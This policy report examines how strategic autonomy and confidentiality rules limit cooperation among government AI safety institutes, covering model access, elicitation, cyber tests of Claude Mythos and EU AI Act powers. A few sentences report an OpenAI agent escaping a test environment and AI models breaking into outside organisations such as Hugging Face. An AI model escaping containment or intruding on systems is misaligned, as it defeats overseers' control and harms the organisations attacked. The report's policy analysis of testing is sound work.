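# Strategic autonomy and confidentiality as limits on cooperation among AI safety institutes

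## AI safety institutes and how they work together

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on their risks. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as government bodies that worked on the technical safety of advanced AI rather than on AI policy more broadly, and that had no power to regulate. Their main activity was testing models. They also did research, helped to write standards and acted as a go-between for governments, companies and scientists.

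Some of these bodies have since been renamed. The British body is now the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, the president signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, does the same work. In this report, "institute" refers to all of these bodies.

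### From developer to tester to report

AI safety institutes test models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and had judged too dangerous to release. In a commentary for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Marta Granados Hernández noted that the British institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety. The institute calls this work pre-deployment testing, meaning that an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it.

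To test a model, an institute needs access to a suitable version of it. A model trained to refuse help with a cyberattack will also refuse a tester, who then learns little about what the model could do for someone who got around that training. The American institute's May 2026 agreements therefore provide for developers to supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The agreements also cover further tests after release.

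The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most a model can do. They reword instructions, adjust settings and connect the model to software tools, because a low score may result from a poorly designed test as easily as from a weak model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of exercise. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other is a simulated attack with many steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

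The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges. The model was also the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, taking over the whole network in three out of ten attempts. The institute stressed that the simulated network had no defenders or security monitoring, so the test did not show how the model would fare against a company that had them.

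The report appeared within a week of the announcement. The AI Security Institute later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved further into its development, and published results for that too. The institute tracks the growth of cyber capabilities to help governments prepare, and works with bodies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed far above the institute's earlier trend lines, and the institute was unsure whether they marked a new, faster trend.

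Institutes give some findings to the developer in time to change the product. According to CEPA, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users make biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. A published report on such a flaw would have to leave out most of what the developer needed to fix it. One round of testing can therefore produce a detailed report for the company, another for officials and a less detailed one for the public. A foreign institute might in principle receive any of the three.

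### Who can insist on a test

Anthropic had no legal duty to give the UK institute access to Mythos Preview. The institute has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at the time), but cooperation is voluntary and it cannot impose a decision on a company or government. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had no part in the pre-release evaluation of a later model in the same line, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model.

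The American institute also works by agreement. Its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the two older partnerships continue under updated memoranda. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the new agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

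No statute defines the American institute's purpose, a weakness that Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026. An administration can therefore redirect the institute without going to Congress. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November, said that the institute's staff, who formally belong to the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office.

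NIST, the US federal agency for measurement and standards, lists the center's current tasks on its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page. They include voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations, assessments of rival countries' systems, and representing American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

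One of the institute's foreign partners, the EU AI Office, is such a regulator. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and a developer covered by the Act cannot opt out as it could decline a British request. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the think tank CFG, argued that the AI Office was not an AI safety institute because it was the only body in the group with regulatory powers and had the broadest remit. CFG's researchers also doubted that one office could easily win companies' trust while enforcing rules against them. Araujo and colleagues likewise distinguished it from the British, American and Japanese bodies, but they observed that it has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of institutes. Their view is more useful for questions of cooperation, since the AI Office attends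 the same meetings as the others and receives what they share there.

The companies in the British and American agreements are all American or American-owned, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google. Most other governments with an institute have no frontier developer at home. Australia, Kenya and Singapore can test a foreign model once it is on the market, but before that they depend on what a foreign company or institute chooses to show them.

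Unequal funding widens the gap between institutes. In 2024 the British institute had £100 million, with funding secured until 2030, while the American institute had $10 million for the year and Canada had set aside C$50 million over five years. A small institute has more to gain from a partner's results, but it has less to offer in return.

### The Network

Formal cooperation among the institutes began at the second AI summit, in South Korea, where a group of governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. On 21 November, institutes and equivalent offices met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had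 joined the Seoul agreement by CFG's count, were not members, and neither was China.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) is barely a page long. It describes a forum for technical experts, with four areas of work to start with:

- Research: members plan to advance the study of risks and capabilities and to share the most relevant results.
- Testing: they plan to build common best practices, which may include joint tests and sharing the results of evaluations done at home.
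- Guidance: they plan to encourage shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results.
- Inclusion: they plan to bring in countries at all levels of development by sharing information and technical tools.

The mission statement is not binding. It uses the verbs "plan", "intend" and "aim", and it contains no deadline, dispute procedure or penalty. The drafters attached "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to each of the four areas without stating who decides what is appropriate, and in practice each member decides for itself. A member that shared nothing from its own evaluations would probably not violate the mission statement. The members are also technical offices, and their governments can change their mandates.

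Changes in governments and priorities have so far affected the Network's name more than its membership. After a meeting in Vancouver, which the Australian Department of Industry described briefly, the members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", a word the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain will act as coordinator.

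The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, with company and civil-society representatives present. It still had its ten original members, although Germany, Brazil, Israel and China had since set up institutes of their own. The Network's first best-practice document came out at the same time. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the document, which advises third-party evaluators on how to choose objectives and benchmarks, make results comparable, improve elicitation and keep proper logs. The Americans remain involved, even though their institute's brief is wary of foreign regulation. NIST published the list of agreed practices that preceded the document, as *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus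 Areas*.

### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Agreeing on how to test a model is a much smaller step than testing one together, but everyday language does not clearly distinguish the two. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) define coordination as several parties acknowledging shared views or agreeing to pursue common goals "independently and in parallel", and collaboration as parties pursuing shared goals jointly. They use cooperation as the broader term that includes both. They acknowledge that scholars have not agreed on how to use these words.

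Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, which is separate from the statement of intent that led to the Network. In the Ministerial Statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed that they meant to guide AI towards beneficial uses, but the text itself led to no joint project. Collaboration also counts as cooperation, and their example is a joint safety research and testing exercise by the British and American institutes.

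The Network both collaborates and coordinates. Members collaborated to write the best-practice document, but using it is coordination, because each institute applies the advice to its own tests, on models its partners may never see. Coordination requires less disclosure. Two institutes can adopt the same rules for keeping logs without telling each other anything about a particular model. To test an unreleased model together, they need the developer's consent and some agreement on who sees the results, and they must be willing to let a foreign government watch how they test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological weapon.

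In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), the members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The document lists as an open question what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold, since a public account of a dangerous capability can help someone reproduce it.

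Governments have been answering that question on their own, and the United States has moved furthest towards secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, with the National Security Agency in a leading role. That month, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the American institute to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

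An AI safety institute's foreign partners may have seen more of its work than the public has, but no document the Network has produced entitles them to its findings on what a new model can do. The institute may refuse to share those findings because its state wants to keep its freedom to judge and act alone, or because the information belongs to a company or is classified. Outsiders may be unable to tell which reason applies.

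## Strategic autonomy: depending on another state's models and tests

Strategic autonomy is a state's ability to judge and act on matters it considers vital without needing another state's permission or help. The term comes from defence policy, but governments now apply it to AI. The concept helps explain why an institute may decline to share a finding, or to rely on a partner's, even when the finding contains no secret.

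### From French defence policy to AI

Fejérdy's *European Strategic Autonomy and France* traces the term "strategic autonomy" to France's 1994 defence white paper, and its first use at European level to 2013. In the French government's 2008 white paper, President Nicolas Sarkozy promised armed forces that could guarantee France's freedom of action and its "independent capacity to decide for itself".

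The *French White Paper on Defence and National Security* (2013) says that, to defend itself effectively, a state must be able to assess a situation on its own, decide independently and act freely. AI safety institutes mostly serve the first of these needs. A government that has only another state's test results may be free to decide and act, but its decision depends on that state's judgement.

The French wanted to own their essential military capabilities, but they considered full membership of NATO compatible with strategic autonomy. They had also agreed with Britain on joint programmes and shared facilities in fields as sensitive as nuclear deterrence. They argued that freely chosen dependence on EU partners would strengthen each country's sovereignty by giving them all more resources.

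The EU set itself the same goal in *A Global Strategy for the European Union's Foreign and Security Policy* (Council of the EU, 2016). In the foreword, Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, wrote of "the ambition of strategic autonomy" and added that Europeans serve their priorities best when they do not act alone. The strategy called for a strong European defence industry for the sake of "autonomy of decision and action", but member states stayed sovereign in their defence decisions. They could therefore still disagree about how to use their shared autonomy.

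In India the term has more to do with keeping several partners. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told a security conference in Singapore that the partnership with Russia was "a measure of our strategic autonomy", according to The Week's *Shangri-La Dialogue* (2018). The Hindu noted that Modi treated India's ties with Russia, the United States and China as equivalent. Malik (2026), in *India's Strategic Autonomy in Practice*, applies the same thinking to trade, arguing that India should find customers beyond the United States and suppliers beyond China, so that other countries come to depend on India too.

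By 2026 European politicians were using the language of strategic autonomy about chips and AI models. Xiao (2026), in *Munich in the Age of AI*, compares the 2024 and 2026 meetings of the Munich Security Conference. In 2024 the Biden administration was promoting a common transatlantic approach to AI safety. In 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, Keir Starmer and Emmanuel Macron all called for Europe to rely less on others for technology, and the European Parliament had just adopted a non-binding report in favour of a "European tech stack". Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, does not see this as a break with the United States, since Europe still wants to work with Washington on safety standards.

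### Four ideas that people confuse with it

A state can keep its sovereignty, the legal authority to decide, while losing the means to use it. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to temporarily suspend two models for all users, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some companies kept an earlier version. ENISA lost access even though European governments' legal powers had not changed.

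A state can be autonomous without being self-sufficient, provided that the suppliers it buys or borrows from cannot dictate to it. France, for example, shares nuclear facilities with Britain and still regards its deterrent as the ultimate guarantee of its sovereignty.

Protectionism, or shielding domestic firms from foreign competition, can work against autonomy. Malik wants India to open parts of its market to China in exchange for investment in manufacturing, and to use the result to widen its choice of partners.

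Leading the world in a technology does not make a state autonomous. The Dutch company ASML is far ahead of its rivals in lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes how Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting the most advanced machines to China, although ASML objected. The Biden administration later reportedly proposed applying a US rule that covers foreign products made with American technology if the Dutch did not tighten their controls.

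### Two interests under one name

The United States and Japan both want to act independently in AI, but they start from different positions. The United States has most of the frontier developers and wants to be free to use and protect its lead. According to Calcara and Meyers, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats other countries' reliance on American chips, models and software as good for American security.

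National interest limits what an American institute offers foreign institutes. Sharing its elicitation methods would reveal how much American agencies know about a model's weaknesses, and a detailed test result could give a foreign regulator grounds to act against an American company.

A country without a frontier developer, such as Japan, wants to avoid depending on a foreign company's model, a foreign institute's tests or the goodwill of either, and this limits what it will accept from partners. Suppose the American institute tells a partner, in a one-page summary, that a new model gives no useful help with biological weapons. The partner cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the testers gave up too early. It asks for the prompts and logs, the Americans refuse, and the partner decides not to rely on the summary, even though both sides wanted to cooperate. Sending the logs would have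 helped the partner check the result, but it would also have disclosed material the Americans want to keep confidential, so there may be no amount of sharing that suits both.

Something similar happened with Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Calcara and Meyers reported in April 2026 that the Netherlands was hesitant to join an explicitly American project that sidelined the EU. France at first opposed EU participation, according to Brookings, and the EU joined only in late June.

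Britain has both interests. Other institutes want its test methods and results, but it depends on American-owned companies for the models.

### How independent are the institutes?

To judge a model for itself, an institute needs access to the model, computers, skilled staff and test methods that it understands. If a company refuses access, the institute also needs the legal power to require the company to grant it. Britain, the EU, India and Japan have very different combinations of these.

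Britain has had the best access to models outside the United States, but only while companies agree to it. When its institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the other three had to rely on what Anthropic and the British institute published. Brussels later negotiated with Anthropic, and by September ENISA was testing a successor, Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

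Testers need less computing power when a model stays on the developer's servers, because they can send it questions over the internet. They need their own hardware to run a model themselves, which they can do with open-weight models, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download. India is fairly well placed to do this. Its government offers more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at ₹65 an hour, according to ISPP's *India's AI Push* (2026).

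Calcara and Meyers put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 4 percent. In Japan, a government-selected project called Noetra plans to build models for robots on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Brookings points out that using these chips exposes the project to American jurisdiction. The British institute can spend more on computing than most, but any cluster of American chips would be exposed in the same way.

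The EU is short of staff. The unit in charge of its new enforcement powers had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

A 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warned that the Indian government did not necessarily have people who could test AI systems. India was then still debating whether to have an institute, and announced one in January 2025. Japan can draw on AIST, a national research institute that takes part in Noetra, but building models for robots is different work from testing for dangerous capabilities. Britain's long-term funding should make it easier to keep experienced testers.

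Britain also has its own test methods, such as the simulated corporate network, and a record of earlier results to compare new models with. Japan and the EU work on shared methods through the Network. India is not a member, so it can use the Network's published advice but has no formal role in drafting it. According to the Carnegie essay, some of the Indians who wanted an institute argued that creating one on India's own terms would help stop rich countries from dominating global norms.

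Neither the British nor the Japanese institute can force a company to hand over a model. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, notes that the declaration India secured at its AI summit in February 2026 is non-binding, so it gives Indian testers no right to demand a model from a developer. Only the EU has strong legal power over the companies.

### Can law replace access?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the powers build on one another:

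- The AI Office can demand documents and information from any developer of such a model.
- If these are insufficient, or the expert panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

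*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines access broadly. A company may have to provide its source code, the model's weights and every level of access its own employees have. It must not impose technical limits that hinder a proper evaluation. The European Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that its staff cannot see what the testers try. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings.

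The AI Office began with its mildest power, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations. The companies had volunteered some documents, which the Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

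These powers can replace a company's consent, but they may apply too late. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the text published online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This makes it doubtful that the Commission can evaluate a model still in development, which is when pre-deployment testing is most useful, although Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models before release. Legal experts also dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, including the OpenAI agent's escape from a test environment.

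A regulator also has to know about a model or incident before it can ask about it. After OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported his remark in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The British institute has an advantage here because companies that invite it to test a model tell it about the model in advance.

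The AI Office is also short of staff, and weights and source code are of little use without engineers to examine them. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the July figure. The office's workload is also growing. An amending law that took effect on 27 July made it the sole supervisor of AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

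The Act binds companies that offer models in Europe, but not the American government. If the American government forbade a developer to let foreigners use a model while the Commission demanded access to it, the developer would have to disobey one of them or keep the model out of Europe. The Commission's power comes from the size of the European market, and it weakens if a company can afford to release its best models there late. The Act also excludes military and national security uses.

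### Does pooling cost autonomy?

Institutes with little access and few staff could combine their efforts, but each would give up some control. If five institutes built a joint laboratory for cyber tests and each let its own team shrink, a member could no longer check a result it doubted, and it would have little testing capacity of its own if it left. If the members had to vote on what to test, a government with an urgent worry might have to wait for partners who did not share it.

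Pooling may also anger a more powerful partner. According to Brookings, Washington could respond to a joint effort by middle powers with licence conditions on advanced chips, or could use security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Brookings points to a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which treats Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a China-led organisation, and Reuters could not determine whether officials would send the letter. But Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover a group with no connection to China.

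The counterargument is that a small institute has little autonomy to lose. On its own, it may be able to test a few open-weight models, but it must rely on what others say about the rest. With partners, it could afford specialists in biology or cyber security and could check American or British results. The French made this argument about defence in 2013. The EU's AI Office is an example in AI, because 27 countries share a single enforcer. A developer would find it much easier to give up sales in one small country than in the whole EU.

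Pooling staff and computers helps institutes design tests and run open-weight models. It does not give them access to closed models unless they bargain together or have legal backing. Each institute also gives up less control if it keeps enough staff to repeat part of a joint test at home.

Brookings favours what it calls modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would pool whatever requires scale, including large training runs, computing and testing, while each country would control how it used the results. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate or block them. Each country could still work with American or Chinese firms.

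The plan is mainly about industrial AI and would cost several hundred billion dollars, far more than the tens of billions available from existing European schemes. Judging by the British institute's budget, joint testing would be much cheaper and might be a more realistic first step. Brookings also warns that a shared body needs money and a clear responsibility for delivering something. It contrasts the aircraft maker Airbus, which had both, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and pilot projects without producing a competitor to the American providers.

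Calcara and Meyers are less hopeful about Europe acting together. They argue that Europe already has leverage through ASML and the Belgian chip research centre IMEC but struggles to use it collectively, partly because member states regard export controls as a national matter. They fear that relations with the United States will drift into "managed interdependence", meaning unequal leverage and case-by-case bargaining. Brookings quotes the same phrase from one of its earlier reports, where it describes a goal.

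Calcara and Meyers want Europe to develop more choke points in the supply chain so that Washington has to consider European interests, while Brookings thinks that using them as leverage would invite a confrontation. For now, Calcara and Meyers recommend regular dialogue and joint risk assessments. They expect export controls to become less effective as AI capabilities spread through models and software, which would make transatlantic work on standards and monitoring more important. Much of that work falls within the institutes' field.

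*Moving beyond competition*, a Cambridge report by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, suggests that states first cooperate on subjects where doing so threatens their autonomy least. It analyses 714 policy documents that the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD issued between 2016 and March 2024. It recommends starting with agriculture, education, healthcare, the environment and cybersecurity, while states keep their autonomy in sensitive areas. Countries with technical expertise and good diplomatic networks could act as "honest brokers".

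Documents of this kind are better evidence of the aims organisations will state publicly than of what their members would give up. Cybersecurity is also an odd choice for a list of safer subjects. States share an interest in defending their networks, but a government may not want to share the results of testing how well a model can attack one.

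## Confidentiality: who owns a secret and who may pass it on

A government may be willing to share a test result but have no right to. Confidentiality is a duty, set by law, contract or classification, that limits who may receive a piece of information and what they may do with it. For a single report, an AI safety institute can owe this duty to the company that lent it a model, the security agency that helped test the model and a foreign partner. Even if the company gives permission, the institute still has to ask the others.

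The information that institutes handle falls into four groups:

| Information | Who controls it | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Classified state information, such as what an agency knows about making chemical weapons | The agency that produced it | Damage to national security |
| Company secrets, such as model weights, source code and unreleased models | The developer | Competitors copy the work or learn the company's plans |
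| Dangerous information, such as elicitation methods and unpatched software vulnerabilities | Whoever happens to hold it | Criminals, terrorists or hostile states use it |
| Material from regulatory investigations, such as documents that a regulator has demanded | The regulator, within legal limits | The case collapses, or officials use a company's documents for something unrelated |

The groups overlap. Suppose testers discover a sentence that switches off the safeguards of an unreleased model. The discovery concerns a company's product, it would help a criminal, and officials may classify it.

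### Classified state information

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), American officials may classify information only if they have specific authority to do so and can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The information must concern a subject listed in the order, such as weapons of mass destruction, weaknesses in infrastructure, or scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. A company's own model would not normally meet that last condition, but a government report on the model would.

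The order sets three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious" and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". An official with significant doubts about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure which of two levels applies must choose the lower.

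Testers may have no authority to classify anything. If they find something they believe should be classified, they have to protect it as though it were and promptly send it to an agency with the right expertise and authority. That agency has 30 days to decide. A foreign partner would presumably have to wait for the decision.

A person may read classified information only if they have a clearance (an agency has judged them eligible for access), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need to know (their work requires the information). A cleared biologist at an institute therefore cannot read a colleague's secret file on cyberattacks out of curiosity, and neither can a cleared visitor from an allied institute.

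Britain has similar rules for the secrets that other countries send it. According to the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), a guide for security officials, staff need one level of vetting to see foreign material up to Secret and a more demanding one for Top Secret. Officials vet only people with a confirmed need for access, so an institute cannot clear its whole staff in advance for a possible joint project. Researchers who are not British usually need the partner country's written approval before they see its Confidential or Secret material, which is awkward for an institute that recruits AI specialists from around the world.

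### Originator control and security agreements

Whoever produced a piece of information decides whether a recipient may pass it on. This rule is called originator control or, between states, often the third-party rule. Without it, an agency that told one ally something would in effect be telling that ally's allies too, so it would probably share less with everyone.

Britain applies the rule even to unclassified foreign information. The UK government tells its officials that they may not publish such information or give it to a third party without the originator's authorisation. They may use a partner's classified information only for the purpose for which the partner provided it. If Japan sent the British institute a classified test result to help it check its methods, the institute would have to ask Japan before using the result to advise a ministry on buying the tested model. A damaging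 disclosure of another state's confidential information is a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989.

The American rules are looser for sharing between the country's own agencies. An earlier White House order defined control of information as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to it. The White House order of 2009 lets an agency pass a classified document to another American agency without the originator's consent, as long as the readers meet the conditions for access and the originator has not marked the document as requiring consent. Documents from before the order took effect still require consent, though an agency can waive this for information it originated.

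An agency that wants to give another agency's secret to a foreign government can ask the originating agency for consent. It can also rely on a statute, the order and its implementing directives, or a direction from the president. The originating agency therefore has no absolute veto. If the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, refuses to let Japan see a test result, the president can overrule it. If the president doesn't, that is a political choice, even if the institute's staff can truthfully tell their Japanese colleagues that the decision isn't theirs to make.

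States usually agree on how to protect each other's secrets before they exchange any. Britain negotiates General Security Agreements, binding treaties in which each side promises to protect the other's classified information roughly as well as its own. The governments have to match up their classification levels. Britain has no Confidential level, for example, so it generally handles a partner's Confidential documents as Secret, which means stricter storage and vetting. The Ministry of Defence also makes narrower arrangements for defence information, often as memoranda of understanding.

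In March 2020 Britain had General Security Agreements with eight countries: Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Luxembourg, Poland and Spain. Of these, only France and Japan are members of the Network. Britain has long shared intelligence with the United States, Canada and Australia through other channels, so a country's absence from the list does not mean Britain shares no secrets with it.

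A security agreement does not entitle a partner to any particular document. British officials may hand over classified material only if five conditions hold:

- There is a demonstrable business reason to provide it.
- The recipient has a clear need to know.
- The originator has consented in advance.
- The partner is able and willing to protect the material.
- The two sides have agreed on suitable security arrangements.

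A treaty settles the last condition and helps with the fourth. The other three come up again with every document.

The Network's mission statement contains no security rules of this kind. For any two of its ten members to be able to exchange classified results, they would need up to 45 bilateral agreements or one agreement covering all ten. They would still need the originator's permission each time they shared a result.

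### Company secrets and access agreements

Developers give the American and British institutes access to their models under voluntary agreements, so a developer's secrets are protected mainly by the terms it has negotiated. Those secrets include test results as well as weights, because a competitor can learn from a pre-release result that a new model exists, roughly when it will appear and what it does well.

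NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, lists some terms of the American institute's May 2026 agreements. Evaluators from across the government may take part in tests, and the agreements support "information-sharing" and voluntary product improvements. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The announcement does not mention foreign institutes. Unless an agreement allows the American institute to show a partner what it has learned about a developer's model, it is safest to assume that it needs the developer's permission.

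The terms of the separate federal testing scheme are a little clearer. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The access is subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". A developer could therefore limit what officials do with the model and whom they tell about it, and require precautions against dishonest employees. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline to take part, because the order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

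Company secrets often lose much of their value when the product goes on sale. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible instead of early checkpoints. If so, a foreign institute that waited a few weeks might be asking for something far less sensitive. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information into tiers by risk and likewise treats results from pre-deployment tests as less sensitive once the model is released.

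Company secrets are also simpler to release than state secrets, because a single owner can agree to release them. A foreign institute can ask the developer directly instead of going through a partner institute, as Brussels did when it negotiated with Anthropic over access to Mythos. The foreign institute then needs no permission from the British or American testers, but it has to run its own tests.

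### Information that is dangerous in anyone's hands

A tester who wants to know whether a model can help with a biological weapon has to find a way to make it try. Thurnherr points out that someone planning an attack could use the same method. Leaked results may also alert an attacker to an approach they would not have considered. A leak becomes more likely as more people hold the information.

Some information is dangerous to share even with its owner's consent. A developer might agree to let ten institutes see how testers got past its safeguards, but a terrorist could still use the method if it leaked from any of them. An institute deciding whether to share therefore has to consider how well the recipient protects information and whether it needs the details. A partner setting up its own biological tests may need them, while a summary might be enough for one that only wants to know how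 much risk a model poses.

Information is not legally protected merely because it is dangerous. If nobody has classified it and no contract covers it, the people who hold it have to judge for themselves whether to pass it on. For example, an institute that invents an elicitation method while testing an open-weight model may not owe anyone a duty of confidence.

Software vulnerabilities are a special case because keeping them completely secret leaves everyone exposed. Usually only the software's maker can repair the flaw, and the maker may be in another country. The White House order of June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure check reported vulnerabilities and coordinate the patches. There is much less reason for secrecy once most users have installed a patch, whereas the reason remains for an elicitation method that keeps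 working on one model after another.

### Article 78 and material from investigations

Because the EU AI Office can demand information from companies, Article 78 of the EU AI Act sets confidentiality rules in law rather than leaving them to contracts with developers. The article binds the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. It covers trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, legal proceedings, security interests and classified information. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

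These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 under Article 113 of the EU AI Act, a year before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Legislators amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but *Article 78* has not changed since its adoption. *Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble, gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities as the reason for the rule.

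Inside the EU, the rule on passing information along is weaker than originator control. When national authorities and the Commission exchange information in confidence, the recipient must consult the authority that supplied it before disclosing it, but does not need that authority's consent. The rule is also badly drafted. On a narrow reading, the duty to consult applies only to certain high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities, and only where disclosure would endanger public and national security.

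Under Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with authorities outside the EU where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must already have a confidentiality arrangement with the recipient "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". Sharing is optional, so a foreign institute that meets every condition can still receive nothing.

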